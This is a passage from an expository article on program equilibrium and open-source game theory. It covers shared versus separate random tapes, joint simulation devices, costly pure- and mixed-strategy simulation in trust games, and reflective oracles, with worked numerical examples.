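The players can produce such a tape themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player choose a random seed of k bits and write it into her program. The programs combine the seeds bit by bit, giving 1 if an odd number of seeds have a 1 in that position and 0 otherwise, and use the result to seed a generator. If at least one player chooses her seed at random and the others choose theirs without knowing it, every combined seed is equally likely. But a player who sees all the other seeds before choosing her own can pick the tape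 she wants. An unpredictable random value published after the players have submitted their programs would also work.

A finite seed allows only finitely many tapes, so one of them has the largest T. A program that counts this T can't be a simulation, because the run that started it would need a larger T. It can therefore defect without being punished. In the prisoner's dilemma, this could in principle undo all the cooperation. If both programs defect at the largest T, neither loses anything by defecting at the next largest, and so on down to 0. Finding the largest T requires searching all possible seeds, so Cooper and colleagues hope that a long seed would make the weakness hard to exploit in practice, but they leave the question open.

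### Leaving the coin to a device

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a trusted third party supplies a random signal after the players have committed themselves, and the players can use it to coordinate their actions. The players have private information. For example, a country could avoid a war by proving its military strength, but doing so would reveal a weak point to the inspectors. Players can therefore agree to disclose information only to those who keep to the agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a natural source of randomness could replace the third party.

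In the version with programs, as Cooper and colleagues describe it, a shared device also decides when to stop simulating. The device tracks how many runs deep each program is and gives the same answer to all programs at the same depth. If the answers are "continue" for the live programs, "continue" one level down and "stop" at the next, all the runs end together at that level. The shared tape 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 has the same effect when ε is 0.2, but Cooper and colleagues' programs track the depth themselves by cutting the tape. The device must not reveal the depth, because a program could then detect that it was live and defect safely.

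DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs also output their probabilities, which the other programs can read directly. Each program therefore needs to run each opponent only once before it either plays its part in the agreement or punishes the deviator. Cooper and colleagues' programs get a single action from each run and have to rely on a longer record.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) assign both the simulation and the random choice to a device that has all the agents' source code. With a small probability, say 1%, the device does not simulate and the agents must act immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the whole situation, including itself, and shows the agents what happened at every level of simulation before they act. Payoffs depend only on the real agents' actions.

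The simulated agents need a device too. If the device ran just one simulation, of agents without a device, the real agents would know they were real because they had watched it. They would then defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the simulation showed. When simulated agents can also watch simulations, an agent that has just watched seven can't tell whether it is real or part of an eighth. Kovarik and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance of refusal, an agent has a 1% chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched. Most of the usual methods for assigning such probabilities give the same result.

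They prove that the arrangement gives the same expected payoffs as an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts 99% as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the probability that the real action comes in a given round equals that round's weight in the repeated game. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, and it covers unfair outcomes as well as good ones. For example, one agent could insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and defect from then on if the other refused. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would agree to use the device only if it made them all better off.

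All this depends on the agents being unable to distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals whether it is in a simulation. The problem is smaller for Cooper and colleagues' programs, because their only inputs are source code and tapes. The device also has to keep its coin tosses secret until the agents' code is final, since a player who knew the number of simulations could time her agent's defection.

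## Separate random sequences: deviations that simulation fails to catch

Without a shared tape, a program that runs another can still choose the copy's random values, but the only live tape it can give the copy is its own. Cooper and colleagues study this case as the uncorrelated program game. Each program receives the other players' source code and a single tape, and the live tapes are independent.

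The program for this game works almost exactly like the one for the shared tape, but it uses its own tape to find T, the number of values before the first one below ε, and runs the copies on shortened versions of that tape. The runs still end with probability 1. But each live program now has its own T, so one may act immediately while another responds to a record of nine steps. The records also come from different tapes, so one program's record may contain a defection that another's lacks.

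### The three pirates

Cooper and colleagues use a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces to show what can go wrong. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs his client one piece if nobody defects. If at least two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, even if the third defects.

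Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers the agreement in which everyone cooperates and gets 10. Programs with a shared tape can also sustain this agreement by hiring lawyers after any defection. A pirate who starts defecting at some step gains 4 if the live run is at that step and loses 1 if the live run comes later, so the agreement holds for ε up to 1/5.

Suppose now that each pirate has a separate tape and that all three programs cooperate with one another. Pirate 1 then replaces her program with one that finds the first value below ε on its tape and reads the next value. The new program defects if that next value is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

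Suppose ε is 0.2 and pirate 2's live tape starts 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6. His T is 2, so his program runs pirate 1's program on two tapes, one starting 0.1, 0.6 and the other starting 0.5, 0.1, 0.6. In both runs the first low value is 0.1 and the next value is 0.6, so both copies defect. Copies nested inside other runs use the same 0.6, because no run removes the 0.1. If the fourth value had been 0.9, every copy would have cooperated, so pirate 2's record amounts to one sample of pirate 1's behaviour, however long it is.

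A less careful deviator would be easier to catch. Suppose her program defected whenever the first value on its tape was above 0.91, which happens in 9% of live runs. Each step of the record starts at a different value, so each gives the others a new chance to see a defection. We calculate that with ε at 0.1, a record of eleven steps would contain at least one defection in 65% of cases.

Pirate 1's actual program reads one random tape in its live run, while its copies read different tapes supplied by pirates 2 and 3. The program defects in the live run with probability 3/4, and pirates 2 and 3 each see their copy defect with probability 3/4. These three events are independent. With probability ε, each of the other pirates acts without simulating her program, which only helps her. A pirate who sees no defection has to cooperate, because he sees the same record he would see if she had kept to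 the agreement.

If the others respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and she gets 9. With probability 7/16 there is at most one lawyer. She then gets 14 three quarters of the time and 10 otherwise, which averages 13. Her expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, she gets 14 whenever she defects herself. When she cooperates, she gets 10 only if neither of the others has seen a defection, which has probability 1/16, and nothing otherwise. Her expected payoff is

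3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32.

Both payoffs are higher than the 10 she gets for cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that the others can't do better by mixing the two responses. So full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. With a shared tape, the same deviation would fail. By our calculation, the others would both hire lawyers exactly when she defected, and she would average 9.25 + 3.75ε, which is at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5.

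The choice of 3/4 matters. If she defects with probability q, the formulas in Cooper and colleagues' appendix give her 10 + 4q − q² − 4q³ against lawyers and 14q + 10(1 − q)³ against defection. We calculated both payoffs for several values of q.

| Probability of defecting, q | Payoff if the others hire lawyers | Payoff if the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
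| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Defection is a good punishment for a pirate who rarely defects, because it mostly hits her when she is cooperating and has 10 to lose, while lawyers are better for one who nearly always defects. When q is between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither punishment works.

The others would also need to know q to pick the right response, and they can't learn it from a single sample. Oesterheld told Filan that even in the prisoner's dilemma, it is unclear how a program should treat an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time instead of always.

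### One sample against two

Another of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows that more samples can help. Player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2, or greedy, keeping everything. Both players prefer the fair split to player 1 keeping her money, but player 2 would like to be greedy.

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once, on random values of its own, and sends the money only if the copy is fair. Player 2 submits a program that is greedy with probability q. The following derivation is ours. Player 1 sends the money with probability 1 − q, and player 2 then gets 2(1 − q) + 6q on average, or 2 + 4q. The two events are independent, so player 2's expected payoff is

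(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This reaches its maximum of 2.25 at q = 1/4, so some greed earns more than none. Player 1 then averages exactly $3, the same as if she had kept her money.

If she runs the copy twice on independent values, and sends the money only if it is fair both times, player 2 can expect

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³.

When 0 < q ≤ 1, 6q² is larger than 4q³, so he does best with q = 0. A program that is greedy a quarter of the time would now earn him only about 1.69. Two samples are just enough here. If being greedy paid $7 instead of $6, a small q would again be profitable, and player 1 would need a third sample.

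Player 1's program can get the two samples from one tape by giving the odd-numbered entries to one copy and the even-numbered entries to the other. The long record in Cooper and colleagues' standard program wouldn't work for this, because player 2 could base his decision on the entry after the first low value, as pirate 1 did.

The double check is easy in this game because only player 2 needs watching. Player 1 can't do better than the $4 it gets by sending the money, so player 2's program can be fair without running anything. The pirates all have to watch one another, so if they ran several new copies of each program, the number of runs would multiply again. A program can safely take several samples only if it places all the copies on earlier steps than its own.

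Cooper and colleagues also give a quick test for whether their standard programs will fail. When a player deviates very rarely, the deviation and the punishment almost never fall in the same live run, so we can count their effects separately. The agreement can't hold if she gains more by deviating while everyone else keeps to it than the others can take from her while she keeps to it. In the trust game, player 2 gains 4 by being greedy and loses 2 when player 1 keeps the money, so the agreement fails. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player gains 1 and loses 3, so the agreement passes the test. The pirates' agreement also passes, since a defector gains 4 and each of the others can take 10 from her, but it still fails at q = 3/4.

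The long record is still useful when the agreement itself involves some greed. In a milder version of the trust game, a greedy player 2 keeps $4 and returns $2. Player 2's program can be fair on odd-numbered steps and greedy on even-numbered ones, and player 1's program keeps the money only if it detects greed on an odd-numbered step. For small enough ε this is an equilibrium, and both players average about $3. Oesterheld's earlier two-player program can't support this equilibrium because it responds to a single action, and a single greedy action could be either agreed or a violation.

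### Defecting only at great depth

Cooper and colleagues prove that no program, however clever, can rescue the pirates' agreement purely by simulation. They call a program simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them. It may run them against one another or against made-up opponents, which must also be simulationist. Otherwise a program could learn about an opponent's source text by running that opponent against a third program that reads source text. The proof also excludes programs that run forever to punish somebody.

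The argument depends on how deeply a program's simulations are nested. A program that runs no other program on a given tape has depth 0 on that tape, one that runs only programs of depth 0 has depth 1, and so on. A deviator can take the program she was supposed to submit and make it measure its own depth on the current tape. If the depth is at least, say, 3, the new program defects. Otherwise it does what the original would have done.

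Suppose a player's program defects only when it runs at depth 3 or more. If another player's live run has depth 3, every copy of her program inside it has depth 2 or less and keeps to the agreement. Only a run of depth 4 or more can contain a copy that defects, so the other players can detect her deviation only if their own runs are that deep. Since the live tapes are separate, her program may run deep enough to defect while theirs are too shallow to detect it.

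This leads to a contradiction for the pirates. Assume that some simulationist programs sustain full cooperation. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4. Suppose she defects whenever its depth is t or more. If the others punish her by defecting, she gets 14 with probability at least 3/4, for an average of at least 10.5. So they must use lawyers, and she gets 9 only if both of them hire one.

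Suppose, generously, that pirate 3 always notices. Write p for the probability that pirate 1 defects and r for the probability that pirate 2 notices. She gains 4 if she defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 whenever he notices. To deter her, the punishment must satisfy

4p(1 − r) − r ≤ 0, or r ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

When p is at least 3/4, this requires r to be at least 3/4 as well, so pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and by the same calculation, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This is impossible, because t was the greatest depth that program reached that often.

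So simulationist programs with separate tapes can't reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. His programs compare source texts, so they detect a changed text in every run, whatever the tapes contain. A program that required a proof of cooperation would also catch pirate 1's original deviation every time, because no sound proof could show that her program cooperates on every tape.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of deviation does no harm. By our calculation, a player who defects with probability p gains p and loses 3r if the other program detects it with probability r, so r = p/3 is enough to deter defection. Each program can therefore reach greater depths less often and still deter defection.

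### When payoffs add up player by player

The prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem because each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all such games. Any payoffs that the players can achieve with separate coins, and that give every player more than her minimax value, occur in some equilibrium of their standard programs with separate tapes.

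A program has no information about which values the other programs are reading, so its own tape gives it the same probability of each action as a shared tape would. Separate tapes change only how often certain actions coincide. This doesn't affect average payoffs when each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. In such a game, players can therefore get any average payoffs with separate tapes that they could get with a shared one.

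In the game with two workers and a referee, a worker gains 5 by defecting, and each of the other two players takes 3 from her in response. If she defects with probability q, each of their programs sees it with probability at least q(1 − ε). Her gain is therefore at most

5q − 6q(1 − ε),

which is negative when ε is below 1/6. The shared tape had the same limit. With separate tapes, the referee will sometimes fine a worker who is cooperating in the live run and leave a defecting one alone, but the fines cost her the same on average.

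### What remains open

Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach when the payoffs don't add up in this way. Their theorem gives a condition that every such equilibrium must meet, but the condition may not be sufficient. They sketch a more general program that takes several independent samples of each opponent at early steps and one at later steps. It also checks whether an opponent's action was the right response to what that opponent had seen, so that it doesn't punish a program for punishing someone else. They conjecture what such programs can achieve but don't prove it.

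The sketch also lets different players' programs stop at different rates. Cooper and colleagues illustrate why this could matter with a government and 99 citizens, who agree that the government will stay democratic and everyone will pay taxes. A government that becomes a dictatorship gains 1, or loses 100 if all the citizens evade their taxes. One that stays democratic loses 10 if only some of them evade. A citizen gains 1 by evading taxes in a democracy. Under a dictatorship, she loses 0.1 if she pays and 10 if she evades.

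A citizen who evades very rarely will usually be paying when the punishment arrives, and then it lowers her payoff by only 0.1. To deter her, the government must notice about ten times as often as she evades, so its program must be more likely than hers to reach great depths. But to deter a government that becomes a dictatorship nearly all the time, all 99 citizens must notice at once, so their programs must usually go deeper than the government's. These requirements conflict if each program stops with the same probability at every step.

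Other distributions can meet both. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the government's program has depth 0 80% of the time, each citizen's program has depth 1 99% of the time, and all of the programs occasionally go much deeper. The theorem doesn't rule out the agreement in this case, but nobody has shown that simulationist programs can sustain it.

Two 2026 papers cite this work but address other questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) focuses on programs that search for proofs, because naive mutual simulation can run forever. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) benchmarks algorithms on games in which one player can simulate another.

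## Paying to simulate a robot: learning its action or only its odds

The programs in the last three sections ran one another for free, and every player had the same access. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate, and she has to pay to do it. Alice plays against a robot that Bob has sent to act for him. Before choosing her action, she may pay a fixed cost to simulate the robot. As with the joint simulation device, the robot must not be able to detect that it is being simulated.

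The 2023 model uses pure-strategy simulation, which shows Alice the action the robot has drawn. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues kept the rest of the model but switched to mixed-strategy simulation, which shows her only the probability of each action.

### One robot that randomises, or one of three that don't

Suppose Bob is playing rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wants to play each action a third of the time. He can send a robot that picks its action at random in the live run. Or he can roll a die at home and, depending on the result, send a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper, or one that always plays scissors.

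| What Bob sends | Alice learns the action | Alice learns only the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that randomises in the live run | She always wins | She breaks even |
| One of three fixed robots, chosen by die | She always wins | She always wins |

Bob's two methods are equivalent if Alice doesn't simulate, and also if she learns the action, because then she beats both. They differ only when she learns the odds. Once she has simulated the robot Bob picked, she knows his die roll, just as she would know the result of a coin tossed before submission.

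In general, write u(a, b) for Alice's payoff when she plays a and the robot plays b, p(b) for the probability that the robot plays b, and c for the cost of simulating. With pure-strategy simulation, she finds the best reply to each action and averages the results:

Σ p(b) · maxₐ u(a, b) − c.

With mixed-strategy simulation, she has to find a single reply that is best on average:

maxₐ Σ p(b) · u(a, b) − c.

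For the robot that randomises in the live run, the first expression is 1 − c and the second is 0 − c.

If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to its odds, so she gains nothing by paying to see them. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when they add mixed-strategy simulation, which shows Alice only the odds. Adding pure-strategy simulation, which shows her the robot's action, can eliminate an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, learning the action is worth 1 to Alice, so the usual strategies are no longer an equilibrium if simulation costs less than 1.

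### A trust game in which Alice sees the draw

The main example in the 2024 paper is an investment, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. If Alice lends Bob 100, he can make a profit of 40. His robot either cooperates, which gives each of them 20, or defects and keeps her money, so she loses 100 and he gains 100. If Alice walks out instead, both get 0. Without simulation, a robot that defects never earns Bob less than one that cooperates, so Alice walks out.

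Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn the robot's action. She would trust it if it was about to cooperate and walk out otherwise. If she simulated every time, Bob would always send a cooperating robot, but then she could save the 2 by trusting it without simulating. If she always did that, Bob would send a robot that defects. In an equilibrium with trust, Alice and Bob therefore both have to randomise.

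Suppose the robot defects with probability d. Alice expects 20(1 − d) − 2 if she simulates and 20(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly. The two payoffs are equal when 100d = 2, so d is 2%. A cooperating robot earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates. A defecting robot earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. Alice then averages 20 × 0.98 − 2 = 17.6, and Bob averages 20.

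It makes no difference here whether Bob tosses the 2% coin before he sends the robot or the robot tosses it in the live run, because Alice sees the result either way. The robot takes advantage of her only when it defects and she has trusted it blindly, which happens in 0.4% of plays.

If simulation cost 1 instead of 2, Bob would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate in 80% of plays. Her rate depends on what Bob could gain by defecting, which the cost doesn't change. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues proves more generally that there are finitely many critical costs, and that between them the simulator's strategy can stay constant while the other player's changes linearly with the cost. We calculate that the equilibrium with trust exists in this game up to a cost of about 16.7.

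Simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the old equilibrium remains. If Bob's robot defects at least 90% of the time, Alice's expected gain from simulating is no more than the 2 it costs, so she walks out without simulating, and Bob has no reason to change the robot.

The same paper extends this positive result to a large class of games. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if Bob could commit to an action in advance. Then, subject to a condition on ties, cheap pure-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both.

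### When she sees only the odds

With mixed-strategy simulation, this good equilibrium disappears. Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates, but considers one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she won't walk out over a 1% chance of defection, because trusting still gives her 18.8 on average. Bob's payoff rises from 20 to 20.8. The table shows what happens if he keeps lowering the robot's chance of cooperating and Alice keeps trusting it.

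| Robot cooperates | Alice, before the cost | Alice, after paying 2 | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 28 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

At 85%, Alice just recovers the cost of simulating. Bob can go lower still, because by the time she sees the odds she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back by walking out. She will trust any robot that gives her at least 0 from then on, which means any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or 83.3%. (The model assumes that she breaks ties in Bob's favour.)

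The 83.3% robot is therefore Bob's best choice among the robots that Alice would trust after simulating, and it also earns him more than the others if she trusts blindly. The only other robot worth sending is one that always defects, in the hope of blind trust. But Alice gets 0 from either robot after simulating it, so she gains nothing for the 2 she paid. She therefore stops simulating, Bob sends the robot that always defects, and she walks out. A lower cost wouldn't help, since she would still be paying for no gain.

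With pure-strategy simulation, Alice can trust a robot on the random tapes where it will cooperate and refuse it on the others. If she knows only the odds, she has to treat all the tapes alike, so if she trusts the robot, she also trusts it on the tapes where it defects, and each of those earns Bob 100.

Alice would do better if she could commit to a stricter rule. By our calculation, if she always simulated the robot and refused it when it cooperated less than 95% of the time, she would average 12 and Bob 24. She can't do this in the model, because she must play a best response to whatever she finds, and her best response to a 90% robot is to trust it. This game is played only once, but a person who expected to meet many more robots might keep to the stricter rule to protect her reputation.

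Kovařík and colleagues show that this failure extends to every game where Bob's robot sees Alice's action before it moves, provided the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players. The trust game is one of them, because the robot's action matters only if Alice trusts it. In these games, mixed-strategy simulation can't add an equilibrium that is better for both players. Bob can send a robot that treats Alice as badly as possible after every action but one, and after that one leaves her no more than she could have secured anyway, so she gains nothing by paying to simulate it.

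### A way to trust less

Mixed-strategy simulation works better if Alice has a cautious option that the robot can't detect. In the 2024 paper's example, she can secretly register her business where taxes are higher but the banks are safer. This partial trust gives Alice and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25.

Bob can again start from a robot that always cooperates and lower its cooperation rate, but he has to stop earlier. If the robot cooperates with probability p, full trust gives Alice 120p − 100 and partial trust gives her 35p − 25. The two are equal at p = 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper prints 88.3%). Below this rate, she switches to partial trust and Bob's payoff drops from 29.4 to 11.8. At the switching point, full trust still gives her 5.9, which is enough to pay for the simulation.

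If simulating costs 2, the paper's formulas give an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates in 9 plays out of 29, or 31%, and otherwise gives partial trust. When she simulates, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks out on the one that always defects. Alice averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2, compared with 0 each if she can't simulate.

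Mixed-strategy simulation catches defectors here because Bob randomises between two different robots and Alice can tell them apart. But she can't predict whether an 88.2% robot will defect in the live run. If she could, the equilibrium from the simpler trust game would also work here and give Alice and Bob 17.6 and 20. Alice therefore bears most of their combined loss from her not seeing the draw. The simulation cost also has to be lower, at most about 4.8 by our calculation.

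A cautious option helps only if its ratio of gain to loss is better than that of full trust. Full trust risks 100 to gain 20, while partial trust risks 25 to gain 10. If partial trust instead meant lending half the money, risking 50 to gain 10, both options would break even at 83.3%, and Bob could still go down to that rate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a better ratio is enough for the cautious option to help in a class of games with several levels of trust, as long as Bob values full trust highly enough compared with the other outcomes.

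### Two projects to choose from

Alice may also pay to see the odds if she needs to find out which robot Bob has sent. When trust isn't an issue, as with the two friends from earlier, simulation only helps them avoid missing each other. Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1 at her favourite place, the reverse at his, and both get nothing if they miss each other. Without simulation, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise and average 2/3 each. If Alice can simulate Bob's robot for 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which she averages 1.8 and Bob averages 1. But they could get 2 and 1 without simulation by agreeing to meet at her favourite place.

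The gain is larger when the players also have a trust problem. Another example in the 2024 paper can be described as a choice between a bakery and a bookshop. Alice picks one of the two projects or stays at home, and so does Bob's robot. A player who stays at home gets 1. If they pick different projects, both get 0. If they pick the same one, they play a trust game there. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 99 and Bob gets 40. If she walks out, she gets 10 at the bakery or 9 at the bookshop, and Bob loses 99.

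Without simulation, Bob would be tempted to defect in either project, so Alice would walk out and he would lose 99. Both therefore stay at home and get 1 each.

If Alice can see the odds, Bob can send the bakery a robot that cooperates 109/119 (91.6%) of the time, just enough to make her trust it. For the bookshop, 90.8% is enough. Bob earns 21.7 at the bakery and 21.8 at the bookshop, while Alice gets 10 and 9, so they prefer different projects.

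In the equilibrium, Bob usually sends his robot to the bakery and sometimes to the bookshop. Alice either simulates, so that she can follow the robot, or goes straight to the bakery and trusts it. With a cost of 2, we calculate that Bob picks the bookshop in 2 plays out of 9, and that Alice averages 7.8 and Bob 21.7. She simulates in 129 plays out of 130. (The paper's appendix says 129 out of 259, but this doesn't satisfy its own requirement that Bob be indifferent between the projects. The result holds either way.)

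Kovařík and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is fragile. If Bob picked the bookshop too often, Alice would simulate every time. He could then always pick it, which would leave her no reason to simulate, and both would end up at home again.

### A password that Alice can't predict

In these trust games, Alice does better if she sees the draw, but the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues also has an example in which being able to see it harms both players. Alice invites Bob to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. If he joins, he puts his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password, which Alice can try to guess. If she guesses right, she ends up with 200 and he loses 10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and loses 999.

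There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation Alice doesn't try to guess Bob's, and the startup goes ahead. If she can cheaply simulate Bob and see which password he draws, she will take the money. Bob expects this and refuses to join, so both lose the 100 they would have earned.

Alice would learn from mixed-strategy simulation only that all the passwords are equally likely, which she already knew. Bob's money is safe, so he joins. His unpredictable coin is worth 100 to Alice as well, because without it she would have no startup. But he has to choose the password in the live run, because simulation would reveal one written into a program beforehand.

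The 2024 paper combines this idea with partial trust. Bob again has to protect his profits with a password, but three possible passwords are enough, because Alice loses twice as much from a wrong guess as she gains from a right one. In this game, mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, but pure-strategy simulation doesn't. So neither kind of simulation is better in general.

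The option to simulate can hurt Alice even when simulation is free and she doesn't have to use it. In another example from the 2023 paper, she chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Bob always gets 1 more from left than from right, so he plays left and Alice plays down, which gives her 2 and him 1. Free pure-strategy simulation adds a second equilibrium because it lets Bob commit to playing right. He sends a robot that always plays right, Alice simulates it and plays up, and she gets 1 while he gets 2.

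Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, or for either one of them, so nobody knows an efficient way to predict this for every game.

### Between the odds and the draw

In an older model, from *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy information about what the other has decided. This model lies between the two kinds of simulation because the information is about the actual decision, as in pure-strategy simulation, but may be wrong.

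In the first trust game, suppose Alice can pay 2 for a report of the robot's action that is right 90% of the time. By our calculation, there is an equilibrium in which Bob defects 4.3% of the time and Alice buys the report in 10 plays out of 11, trusting the robot if the report is "cooperate". Alice averages 14.8 and Bob 18.2, not much less than the 17.6 and 20 they'd get with a perfect report.

The report must be right at least five times in six to sustain trust. Bob gets 100 when Alice trusts a defecting robot and 20 when she trusts a cooperating one, so he will cooperate only if she trusts cooperating robots at least five times as often as defecting ones. A less accurate report can't achieve this, and trust collapses as it did when she saw only the odds.

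Alice might also be able to run the robot several times on new tapes but not read its odds directly. Kovařík and colleagues leave this case to future work. They mention a related 2023 paper by Keegan Harris and others, in which a player who wants to persuade someone can first simulate that person several times to learn how they will respond.

Suppose Alice uses the rule from the earlier $3 trust game, trusting the robot only if it cooperates in all n runs. If the robot defects with probability q, Bob's expected payoff is (1 − q)ⁿ(20 + 80q). The table shows our calculations of Bob's best q and the resulting payoffs, before subtracting what Alice pays for the runs.

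| Runs | Bob's best rate of defection | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | −15.6 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 0% | 20 | 20 |

Four runs deter Bob completely, even though exact knowledge of the odds did not. If Alice knew that a robot defected 10% of the time, she would trust it. With four runs, she turns it away if any of them shows a defection. This happens 34% of the time, which is enough to make defection unprofitable. But she has to pay for the runs every time. If Bob's robot always cooperates, she will be tempted to skip them, and he will then be tempted to defect.

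## Reflective oracles: asking for another program's probabilities

Alice could pay to learn the odds of Bob's robot, but the robot couldn't look up hers. If two programs can look up each other's odds, each program's odds depend on the other's. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that such circular questions can still have consistent answers if the device that answers them may sometimes answer at random.

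Two deterministic programs play matching pennies with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. They can't both predict correctly, because one plays the side it predicts and the other plays the opposite side. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program ever stops, would let a program predict ordinary programs, but not another program that uses the same oracle. A second oracle could answer questions about programs that use the first, a third about programs that use the second, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the reflective oracle as the alternative to this infinite hierarchy, since it answers questions about programs that use that same reflective oracle.

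### What a program can ask

A program's query names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and send queries of its own. For programs that always halt, the oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers no.
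- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, for example, a query at 0.6 gets a yes, one at 0.8 gets a no, and one at 0.7 could get either. A program can find M's probability to within about a thousandth in ten queries by halving the range each time. Fallenstein and colleagues also require the random answers to be independent, even when a program repeats a query.

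An oracle that never tossed coins would run into a version of the liar paradox. A program can ask whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at the threshold either answer is allowed. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin. By our calculation, if the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

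### Matching pennies with no coin in either program

The construction by Fallenstein and colleagues gives each player a program that best-responds to the others. In matching pennies, the opponent's program queries the oracle on whether the owner's program shows heads with probability above ½. It shows heads on a yes and tails on a no, because the opponent wins by matching. The owner's program makes the same query about the opponent's program and does the reverse. Neither program tosses a coin or runs the other.

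The table follows what happens if the owner's program favours one side.

| Owner's odds of heads | Opponent's program hears | It shows | Owner's program hears | It shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | yes | heads | yes | tails |
| Below ½ | no | tails | no | heads |

Both rows end in a contradiction. In the first, the owner's program always shows tails, although we assumed that it shows heads more than half the time. So it must show heads with probability exactly ½, and the same argument applies to the opponent's program. The oracle must therefore answer each program's query with a fair coin, and because it tosses a separate coin for each, the two sides match half the time. All the randomness in the game comes from these answers.

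For other games with two actions, call them 1 and 0, the player first rescales her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Write u₁ and u₀ for what she expects from each action, given the other players' programs. Her program describes to the oracle an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + u₁ − u₀)/2,

which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. It then queries this auxiliary program at ½ and takes action 1 on a yes. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may toss a coin, and the player has no reason to mind the result.

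Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries by the rules, and that every Nash equilibrium of their game comes from some reflective oracle. For example, the game between the two friends who want to meet has three equilibria. One oracle sends both to the first friend's favourite place, another sends both to the second friend's, and a third makes them choose at random. No reflective oracle gives these programs the average payoff of 1.5 each that a shared coin would, because its answers to the two friends are independent.

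### Why such an oracle exists

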